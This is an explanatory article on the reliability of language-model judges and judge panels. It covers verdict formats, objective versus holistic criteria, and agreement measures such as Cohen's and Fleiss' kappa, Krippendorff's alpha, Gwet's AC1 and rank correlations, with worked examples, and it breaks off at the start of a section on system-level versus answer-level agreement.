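# How Reliably Panels of Language-Model Judges Rate Objective Criteria and Overall Quality

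## Model judges, panels and the kinds of criteria they apply

A model judge is a language model used to score, label or compare texts, usually ones written by other language models. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists the main uses as comparing models, supplying the reward signal in reinforcement learning, and selecting synthetic training data. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. They found model judges in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, slightly ahead of human evaluation (43%).

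Many research groups now use several model judges at once, called a panel or, in some papers, a jury. Researchers often take agreement among the judges as a sign that their verdicts are right. How good a sign it is depends a lot on what the judges had to decide and what information they had.

### What a judge receives and returns

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the LongJudgeBench test set, describes the judging task formally. A judge receives an instruction and one or more outputs to evaluate. The instruction contains the original question and the form of verdict wanted, and may also include material such as a rubric (a written list of criteria) or a reference (a trusted answer or source text to check against). The judge returns a verdict and, often, a short written reason for it.

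Suppose the question is "In what year did the Berlin Wall fall? Answer in one sentence." Answer A reads "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989." Answer B reads "The Berlin Wall, which had divided the city since 1961, fell on 9 November 1989." Answer C reads "It fell in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up." A judge can handle answer A in three formats:

- Pointwise: the judge sees only answer A and gives it, say, 8 out of 10.
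- Pairwise: the judge sees A and B and picks the better one, or declares a tie. Here it might pick B for the extra detail.
- Listwise: the judge sees all three and ranks them, perhaps B, A, C.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-offs between pairwise and pointwise scoring. Comparing ten models pairwise takes 45 comparisons per question, and the number grows with the square of the number of models. Pointwise scoring avoids that growth, but it can miss small differences, and absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes. The paper also found that pairwise verdicts depend on the order of the answers. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the order was swapped in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 24%. The paper proposes asking the judge twice,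 once in each order, and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times.

Researchers can convert scores and rankings into pairwise preferences by checking which of two answers scored or ranked higher. This makes the formats comparable but discards how far apart the two answers were.

### From one judge to a panel

Zheng and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of models as judges, though others had already used models this way. Benchmarks at the time consisted mostly of questions with short, checkable answers, and their scores did not distinguish a chat assistant from the base model it was built on, although users strongly preferred the assistant. Human votes did distinguish them but were slow and expensive to collect. Zheng and colleagues therefore wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from creative writing to mathematics, and used GPT-4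 in place of human voters. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

That result did much to establish the practice, but it concerned overall preference. Zheng and colleagues noted that they had combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single measure, so the 85% does not measure how well GPT-4 judged any one of them.

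Panels came a year later, in response to complaints that GPT-4 was expensive and that judges tend to favour their own outputs. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed having several smaller models from different companies score each output separately, then combining their verdicts. It used a vote for correct-or-incorrect labels and an average for scores from 1 to 5, because three judges often produced no clear majority on that scale. Researchers already pooled human annotators' labels in a similar way to even out individual quirks and slips. The panel of three models matched human judgments better than GPT-4 did in most of the paper's tests, at about a seventh of the cost. However, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, which casts doubt on the assumption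 that different models make different mistakes.

### Two questions about any criterion

Two questions about a criterion are better kept separate. The first is whether a fact determines the right verdict. The second is whether the judge can identify that fact, because the criterion's wording specifies what to look for or because the prompt contains the necessary material. Papers commonly combine these questions by sorting criteria into objective and subjective.

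In the Berlin Wall example, "The year is correct" is an objective criterion, since 1989 is right and 1991 is wrong whatever anyone thinks. The question and answers don't show which year is right, so a judge without a reference has to rely on what it learned in training. Training covers the Berlin Wall well but may not cover the opening date of a provincial bridge. "The answer is one sentence long" is just as objective, and the judge can check it from the answer alone. "Which answer is better?" is a holistic criterion, meaning that the judge gives one overall verdict and decides how to weigh each answer's qualities. For example, Answer B adds detail that nobody requested, and no fact determines whether that is a merit.

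A criterion can also be defined concretely even if it isn't a matter of fact. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021), a template for documenting evaluations by people, gives the friendliness of a conversational agent as an example. Raters usually give an opinion on it, but they could instead count certain words. Two judges who count greetings and thank-yous will agree very well, but the count may not measure friendliness.

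The same template includes two further distinctions that also apply to model judges. First, for some criteria raters can say in general when an output is fully correct (a grammatical output has no errors), while for others, such as fluency, they can only say which of two outputs is better. Second, raters may assess an output on its own, against the input, or against an outside source, as they do for factual accuracy.

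Five common criteria fall out roughly like this:

| Criterion | Does a fact settle it? | Can the judge see what settles it? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Yes, for most claims | Only with a reference, a search tool or the right knowledge from training |
| Support by sources | Mostly, though loose paraphrase leaves borderline cases | Yes, if the prompt includes the sources |
| Instruction following | Yes for "use one sentence", no for "make it engaging" | Usually, since the prompt holds both instruction and answer |
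| Clarity | No | The whole text is there, but the wording seldom says what to look for |
| Overall preference | No, though facts bear on it | No, because the judge has to supply the weighing |

These positions also depend on the task. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, judges agreed more about factual correctness on short question answering than on summaries (0.68 against 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). *MÖVE* attributes this to short answers being easier to verify, whereas people can disagree about what counts as an accurate summary of a source.

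Published labels do not always match the answer to the first question. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on answers in Indian languages. It classes one criterion as objective, "task quality", which covers verifiable constraints in the task. It classes hallucinations (invented claims) and the accuracy of health advice as subjective, even though facts settle whether health advice is accurate. The labels seem to depend on what a rater can readily check, which is the second question.

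Rewording a criterion helps with only part of this. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes holistic rubrics from analytic ones, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic ones, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. "Does the answer give the correct year?" is atomic, but a judge with the wrong year will still get it wrong. In one set of tasks from LongJudgeBench (Chen and colleagues), judges decided whether a long piece of reasoning ended in the correct answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 60% of the time without help, 56% with a rubric and 89% with a reference. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 71%, 69% and 82%.

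A reference answer can help a judge even when the judge can solve the problem itself. In an early study, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It was misled by the answers under review, even on an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem first and put its solution into the judging prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

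A rubric writer can also put the deciding fact in the criterion, so that "gives the right year" becomes "states that the wall fell in 1989". *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) required that a judge be able to decide each criterion from the rubric and the response alone. Even so, judges diverged systematically from human experts on criteria that left cultural knowledge implicit. Another method is to give the judge tools. The judges surveyed in *Agent-as-a-Judge* can fetch outside evidence before reaching a verdict, which moves factual accuracy along the second scale without changing the criterion.

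Rubric wording can only be made so concrete. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points to terms such as "valid justification" and "appropriate coverage", which have different meanings in different traditions, so a judge must choose one interpretation. Defining the terms in more detail reduces the problem, but borderline cases remain.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent repeated or different judgments of the same output are. Validity is whether the judgments measure what they are meant to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences. There, random error, which scatters repeated measurements, is a problem of reliability, while systematic error, which shifts them all in the same direction, is a problem of validity. The distinction is important for panels because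 averaging many judgments reduces random error but not an error that all of them share.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the claim's style, which a good judge should ignore. Others changed what it asserted, for instance by turning a result that may hold in one river basin into a result for all basins. Human annotators decided which edits altered the correct verdict. The judges held steady under 94.5% of the harmless edits but reacted to only 31.9% of the edits that mattered, so they would have scored very well on a test of consistency alone. The study covers only one criterion, and the two rates need to be read together because a judge with a more sensitive cut-off would react more often to both kinds of edit.

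A judge's ratings can also be invalid because the judge was asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that set out to count the falsehoods that cooperating models asserted. Its judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, including reports of a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored their labels in the original way, so a panel would have confirmed it.

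Papers in this literature use the word "reliable" loosely. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, count agreement with people as one half of reliability and stability under changes of prompt as the other. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lists "judgment validity" as one of four components of reliability. Calling a judge "reliable" may therefore mean that it agrees with people, that its ratings are stable, or both.

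### Agreement with itself, with other judges and with people

Agreement can also be confusing because studies compare different pairs of raters. The simplest comparison is of a judge with itself. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. On MT-Bench conversations, the judges could choose one model, the other or a tie. Qwen 3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Switching off the random sampling of words removes this variation but does little for accuracy. When Qwen 3 labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source, its accuracy was 79.2% without sampling and averaged 79.4% per run with it.

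Comparing judges with each other reveals differences in how they interpret the criterion and in their knowledge, as well as random variation. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), individual judges were reasonably self-consistent but still disagreed substantially with each other. Such comparisons cannot detect a mistake that all the judges make.

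Validating a panel requires a comparison with something outside it, usually human judgments. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software design, reports the relevant figures separately, which is good practice. Any two of its nine model judgments on a yes-or-no criterion agreed 94% of the time on average. A single model judgment agreed with a human reviewer 90% of the time, and the two human reviewers agreed with each other at the same rate. The 94% alone would therefore somewhat overstate how closely the judges matched people, even on these narrow criteria, where one would expect the gap to be small. Yang and colleagues found that only 16% of papers from 2025 explicitly validated a model judge against human evaluation.

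Agreement with human ratings is an imperfect standard. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that studies of text generation often give annotators vague definitions or none, and that work on model judges then changes the definitions. They found that papers using the same human scores to evaluate model judges worded and scaled a popular criterion, the fluency of a summary, differently. Human raters can also be wrong about matters of fact, so verdicts that depend on a fact should be checked against the fact itself.

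## Measuring agreement on labels and scores with kappa and alpha

The 94% agreement between model judgments in *SLR-Eval* is a raw percentage of matching verdicts. Raw percentages are easy to understand but hard to compare, because some verdicts would match by chance, and how many depends on the number of labels and how often each is used. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 1996) gives some simple cases. Two raters who choose between two labels at random, using each equally often, will match half the time, and with four labels they will match a quarter of the time. If both use one of two labels 95% of the time, they will match by chance on 90.5% of items (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Agreement of 90% is therefore well above chance with two equally common labels but slightly below chance with a 95/5 split.

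Researchers usually correct for chance agreement with a coefficient that subtracts the matches expected by chance. They use several such coefficients, which can give very different values for the same data. All of them compare labels or scores item by item, whereas rank correlation compares how judges rank the outputs.

### Cohen's kappa

The best-known coefficient for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

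kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items that both raters gave the same label. Expected agreement is the share they would match on if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as before. Kappa divides the raters' agreement beyond that baseline by the maximum possible agreement beyond it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the baseline and negative for agreement below it.

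Suppose two judges each mark 100 answers as pass or fail. They agree on passing 45 and failing 45. They disagree on the other 10, with each judge passing five that the other fails. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each judge passes 50 answers, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

The chance baseline describes a judge that gives "pass" at the observed rate but without regard to which answers deserve it. The word "chance" is slightly misleading, since using this baseline doesn't mean the actual judges rated at random.

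### Scores and larger panels

Cohen's kappa counts every disagreement the same, so a 4 against a 5 is as bad as a 1 against a 5. That makes little sense for scores. Weighted kappa instead gives each disagreement a weight that depends on how far apart the two scores are:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement)

Quadratic weighting squares the gap between two ratings, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), the raters disagreed most about how easy the models were to access and deploy, but always by a single level. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.912, higher than the unweighted figure.

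Weighting only helps if the scores are spread out. If two judges give nothing but 4s and 5s, every disagreement has the same weight, so weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa. Something like this happened in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts. Two annotators gave the same score for a summary's form 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet their weighted kappa was −0.11. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.85 on another measure in the study, where the values were well spread.

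Fleiss' kappa handles three or more raters. For each item, it takes the share of rater pairs that agree. If two judges pass an answer and a third fails it, one of the three pairs agrees, so that item contributes 0.33. The observed agreement is the average of these shares over all items. For the expected agreement, Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's labels into one set of frequencies, whereas Cohen's kappa uses separate frequencies for each rater.

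Pooling the label frequencies matters when one judge is stricter than another. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), explain that Cohen's version accounts for some of this difference in its expected agreement, which makes the coefficient slightly higher. They recommend pooled frequencies to find out whether other raters would reproduce the same labels, which is normally what one wants to know about a panel. The choice seldom changes the result much. In one of their examples, Cohen's version gives 0.348 and the pooled version gives 0.341.

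Krippendorff's alpha is the most general of these coefficients. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two ratings in the whole data set, regardless of item. The researcher chooses how to measure distance, using 0 or 1 for labels, the squared difference for numerical scores, and other functions for ordered categories. Alpha can be calculated for any number of raters and with ratings missing, which helps when a model refuses to judge an item or returns something unreadable. For unordered labels, alpha nearly equals Fleiss' kappa.

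Hayes and Krippendorff, in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (2007), proposed alpha as that standard measure. Artstein and Poesio agree that it suits many tasks but point out that different distance functions give different alphas for the same ratings. An alpha for scores is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which function it used.

### When almost every output passes

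Now suppose the two judges mark another 100 answers, most of them good. They both pass 88, both fail 2, and split on 10, so observed agreement is still 0.90. But each judge now passes 93 answers, so expected agreement rises to 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.870, and kappa falls to 0.030 / 0.130 = 0.23, a result statisticians call the kappa paradox.

Gwet's AC1 avoids the fall by calculating expected agreement differently. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which examines diagnoses of personality disorder, reports Gwet's objection that kappa's expected agreement can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, when it should never exceed 0.5. For two labels, AC1 sets expected agreement at 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of passes among all verdicts. This reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the labels are equally common and shrinks as they become lopsided,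 while kappa's expected agreement grows. In the second example it is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.130, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.130) / (1 − 0.130), or about 0.89.

| | 45 joint passes, 45 joint fails | 88 joint passes, 2 joint fails |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Researchers disagree about which of these to trust. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, say kappa is biased in such cases and favour AC1. Several recent studies of model judges also favour AC1. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses it because relevant documents are rare in search data, and kappa dropped towards zero wherever the labels were imbalanced. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) reports Fleiss'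 kappa only for completeness, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results.

Artstein and Poesio defend the low value. Reliable judges have to be able to tell the labels apart, and when one label is very common, judges can agree often without doing so. The test should therefore be whether they agree on the rare label. In the second example, each judge fails seven answers, and the other judge agrees on only two of them. Kappa is roughly that proportion, 2/7, minus a small correction.

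Replacing the second judge with a program that passes every answer supports their view. Raw agreement rises from 90% to 93% and AC1 from 0.89 to 0.92, even though the program can't detect a bad answer. Kappa falls from 0.23 to 0. If the panel's purpose is to catch errors, kappa is therefore more informative than AC1, which adds little to the raw percentage.

The kappa of 0.23 is fragile, though, because it depends on the 12 answers that at least one judge failed. If each judge changed one verdict on these answers from pass to fail, so that they agreed on four fails and disagreed on the other eight answers, kappa would double to 0.46. Reporting a confidence interval or the four counts would show this.

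Kappa can also be very low because almost every item in the sample got the same label. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and got a kappa of 0.00. Kappa is always 0 when one rater gives every item the same label and the other does not. This doesn't mean the raters were guessing, but the sample has too few exceptions to show whether they could recognise one, even if AC1 were near 1. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's rule that each label should be common enough to produce at least five matches by chance. In the second example, chance alone would produce about 0.5 cases in which both raters give a fail (0.07 × 0.07 × 100), so meeting the rule would take around 1,000 answers, or a sample with a higher share of bad answers.

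This matters for factual checks because current models get most facts right, so the errors that the check is meant to find are the rare label. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Responding to Common Misconceptions* (Gül, Çolak and colleagues, 2026), two periodontists scored 420 chatbot answers about gum disease from 1 to 5 for accuracy. They gave identical scores to 71.4% of answers and came within one point on 96.9%, but quadratic weighted kappa was only 0.184. Nearly all the scores were at the top of the scale, with averages between 4.46 and 4.88 for the seven chatbots.

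Gül and colleagues attribute the low kappa to this bunching. Bunching does lower kappa, but the experts also didn't agree much about which answers were weaker. When the researchers reread the lowest-scoring answers, they found that some matched the reference answer in substance. The scores support the claim that the answers were mostly accurate much better than they support any ranking of the chatbots.

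Two model judges can also agree about equally often on two labels but have very different kappas. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) studied whether assistants leave out important warnings when they remember that a user likes short answers. Two judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 Flash, checked each answer for the critical points and marked whether it signalled that something was missing. They agreed on 82% of 39,195 critical points, with a kappa of 0.63. They agreed 81% of the time on whether an answer signalled that something was missing, but kappa was only 0.25.

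Solving the kappa formula for expected agreement gives about 51% for the critical points and 75% for the signal, so nearly all of the difference between the two kappas comes from how lopsided the labels were. Cahyono still allowed for the low kappa by counting an omission as silent only if neither judge saw a signal. This makes the count conservative, but it doesn't show which judge was right about the disputed answers.

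Reporting several measures of agreement together is a sensible compromise. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* reports alpha, kappa for each pair of judges and raw agreement, because some safety questions were expected to get an almost unanimous "no".

### Twenty-one judges compared with human labels

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, applied these measures on a much larger scale. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models made by nine providers. The judges compared pairs of answers from three sets:

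- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons labelled by human experts according to preference
- JudgeBench, with 350 items labelled for objective correctness
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of one preferred and one rejected answer

The researchers turned off random sampling. They also disabled or limited built-in reasoning in most of the models that had it, so the results may not hold for judges that reason at length before answering.

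On MT-Bench, raw agreement with the human labels was between 34 and 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, the highest of any judge, was 0.51. For GPT-4o-mini the figures were 80.9% and 0.40. The average gap was 39 points on MT-Bench, about 24 on JudgeBench and about 10 on RewardBench.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but chance can't account for most of it. They put expected agreement on MT-Bench at about one third because there are three possible labels: A, B and tie. With that baseline, raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report about 0.48. A kappa that low would require expected agreement of 0.71. The labels would have to be very lopsided to produce that, and they describe the labels as balanced.

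The gap more likely arises because the two measures cover different items. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that the human experts called ties, while kappa seems to include them. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the two measures are consistent. GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels 94.0% of the time and had a kappa of 0.879, almost exactly what the formula gives when chance agreement is one half. The MT-Bench gap is still useful, mainly as a warning about leaving out ties. The 85% agreement that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 also leaves them out.

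RewardBench is also an extreme case of the label-frequency problem. Its standard setup for this kind of judging puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so the correct label is always "A" and kappa is exactly 0 for every judge, however accurate. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, kappas on the same benchmark ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

The judges' kappa scores varied far more on correctness than on preference. They ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, which measures whether judges pick the correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge can therefore follow human preferences about as well as other judges do and still be much worse at telling which answer is correct.

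Norman and colleagues also had most of the judges repeat their verdicts three to five times, and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well each agreed with itself. Qwen 3 8B was the most stable on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. Across pairs shown in both orders, a judge unaffected by position should pick the first answer half the time, and Qwen's rate was 19 points away from that. On JudgeBench, swapping the answers changed its verdict on 37% of items. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also stable and biased, though less so, with an alpha of 0.988 and a position bias of 12.5 points. But stable judges aren't always biased. Claude Opus 4.6 had an alpha of 0.958 and almost no position bias.

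A judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time it saw the same comparison. Similarly, two judges that both choose the first answer when a comparison is close will agree on those comparisons, and chance correction removes only part of that agreement.

### Where the customary cut-offs come from

Papers often describe a kappa with a word such as "substantial" or check it against a threshold. The cut-off of 0.6 comes from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the scale as slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but thought them a useful guide.

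The cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.8 come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts such as newspaper articles. Krippendorff wrote in a 1980 textbook that researchers in that field generally regarded values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Part of the reason was that below about 0.7, noise in the labels often hides any relationship between two coded variables. Carletta brought these thresholds into language research, along with Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on what the labels are for. The thresholds spread more widely than the caveat. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff was very cautious about 0.67 and later called even 0.8 a low standard.

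The old labels now appear in work with panels of models. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.91 for three models, calls them "almost perfect" and treats them as validating the whole approach, although kappa measures only consistency. Other researchers choose the threshold according to the task. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025) notes that recommended values range from 0.4 to 0.8. It considers higher values more suitable where definitions leave no room for judgment and mistakes have serious consequences, and lower values more likely where the coding is holistic or the truth is uncertain.

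Label frequencies affect kappa and alpha even when the threshold is adjusted to the kind of criterion. The table below shows two hypothetical judges that each correctly label 95% of the good answers and 95% of the bad ones, and that make their mistakes independently. Only the share of bad answers varies.

| Share of answers that are bad | Raw agreement | Kappa | Landis and Koch's word | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
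| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | Almost perfect | 0.81 |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | Substantial | 0.87 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | Moderate | 0.89 |
| 2% | 90.5% | 0.25 | Fair | 0.89 |

The judges are equally skilled in every row, but they meet a kappa threshold of 0.8 only in the first, so kappa is misleading as a measure of skill. Its fall does reflect a problem that matters to anyone planning to act on the verdicts. When only 2% of the answers are bad, just 28% of a judge's "fail" verdicts are correct, and neither raw agreement nor AC1 would show this.

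Switching to AC1 doesn't solve the problem with the cut-offs. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that Landis and Koch's words should not be applied to AC1, because its values aren't comparable with kappa's. In the study of personality disorders, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the same diagnoses counted as "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" by AC1.

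Comparisons between criteria need the same care. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) tested judges on seven criteria for replies to users showing signs of psychosis, such as whether the reply validates a delusion. Kappa between a judge and the human consensus ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, depending on the judge and the criterion. The paper used kappa because it handles unbalanced labels well, which is true in one respect, since a judge that always answers "no" gets no credit. But if some of the seven behaviours were much rarer than others, that would explain part of the range, and a low kappa on a criterion would not necessarily mean that the judges understood it less well.

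## Measuring agreement on rankings

Kappa and alpha measure whether judges give the same labels or scores, which is a stricter kind of agreement than some users of a panel need. If two judges put the same model first, someone choosing a model may not care that one of them gives lower scores. Rank correlation compares only the order in which each judge places the items.

Rank correlations are often much higher than kappa or alpha, especially when judges rank whole systems (the models that wrote the answers). Much of the difference comes from averaging and from the choice of systems, so a high correlation doesn't necessarily mean the judges agree about individual answers.

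### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Spearman's rho uses the gap between the two ranks that each item receives. If d is that gap and n is the number of items, then

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose one judge ranks four systems 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3. Their ranks differ by 0, 0, 1 and 1, so Spearman's rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give 0 on average.

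Kendall's tau counts pairs of items. A pair is concordant if both judges put the same item ahead and discordant if they put different items ahead:

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs)

The four systems form six pairs, and the judges disagree only about the order of the last two systems, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Tau is easier to interpret than rho because, without ties, the share of pairs on which the judges disagree is (1 − tau)/2, here one in six. Tau tends to be lower than rho for the same rankings, so a tau from one paper and a rho from another are not directly comparable.

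Judges who give scores often give two items the same one, and such a pair is neither concordant nor discordant. Tau-b allows for this by changing the denominator:

tau-b = (concordant − discordant) / √(pairs the first judge separates × pairs the second judge separates)

To calculate rho when items tie, researchers give each tied item the average of the ranks the tied items would have occupied. They then calculate Pearson's r, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, on the ranks, because the shortcut formula above is exact only without ties.

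Rank correlation also depends on which items are ranked together. For their long-form test set, Chen and colleagues calculate rho and tau-b among the answers to each query and then average over queries. If they pooled all the answers instead, two judges who both gave low scores to answers on hard questions would correlate well, even if they couldn't agree on which answer to any given question was better.

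### The same order at different levels

Suppose one judge gives five answers scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a stricter judge gives the same answers scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 1 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 |
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.5 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.4 |

The two scores for each answer differ by 2, so the observed squared difference is 4. Kappa divides this by the average squared difference across all pairings of a score from the first judge with a score from the second. That average is 8, so kappa is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. Alpha instead uses the average squared difference between any two of the ten pooled scores, which is 6.67, so alpha is 1 − 4/6.67 = 0.4.

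Which measure matters depends on how someone uses the scores. Both judges would pick the same best answer, but with a pass mark of 7, the first would pass three answers and the second only one.

Real judges can differ this way too. Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, had models draw diagrams of causes and effects from research papers, then had other models judge the diagrams. Two of the judges had a Pearson correlation of 0.895 over 595 evaluations, but their average scores were about 0.12 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation is good evidence that the two judges would rank the models similarly, but the published scores would have been noticeably different with the other judge.

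But judges that agree on order often agree on level too. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three judges scored models' political answers on a five-point scale. The pair of judges with the highest correlation (0.74) also gave identical scores most often (63%), and the pair with the lowest (0.63) did so least often (49%). By contrast, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* that two judges rating the fluency of news summaries roughly followed the experts' order but had negative alphas with them.

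In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) tested whether correlation is enough to qualify a judge. They had 54 models and three human experts score 1,994 answers by how well each matched a reference answer. Thirty-six models reached a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. A second test used kappa to measure agreement. A model passed if its agreement with the experts was no more than one standard deviation below the experts' average agreement with each other, which was 0.80. Only 27 of the 36 passed.

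This shows that a correlation cut-off of 0.80 was too low. It is weaker evidence that kappa measures something correlation misses, because the nine judges that failed also had the nine lowest correlations, so a cut-off of 0.825 would have selected the same 27. The two measures may have agreed because the experts' scale had only three levels and every judge saw a reference, which limits how much harsher one judge can consistently be than another. The measures could diverge much more on a ten-point scale without a reference.

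### Kendall's W for three or more judges

Kendall's W summarises the agreement of a whole panel. It starts by adding up the ranks that each system receives. If the judges agree, some systems collect only low ranks and others only high ones, so the totals are far apart. If they don't agree, the totals are similar. With m judges, n systems and S as the sum of the squared distances of the totals from their average,

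W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

Suppose a third judge joins the two who ranked four systems earlier:

| | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Judge 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 10 | 11 |

The average total is 7.5, so S is 12.25 + 6.25 + 6.25 + 12.25 = 37, and W is 444/540 = 0.82. The three pairs of judges have rhos of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.60, which average 0.73. Without ties, the two figures are always linked:

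mean rho = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

When m judges rank at random, W therefore averages 1/m rather than 0, which is 0.5 for two judges, 0.33 for three and 0.25 for four. This makes agreement look stronger when measured by W than by the mean rho, particularly for small panels. The mean tau for the three judges above is lower still, at 0.56.

### Why judges agree more about systems than about answers

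Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, show how much the unit of comparison matters. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro marked errors in texts that 14 systems had written from data such as weather forecasts and ice hockey results. The researchers then correlated the two judges' marks for single tokens (words or parts of words), for single texts and for whole systems. These are the Pearson correlations, averaged over five kinds of data:

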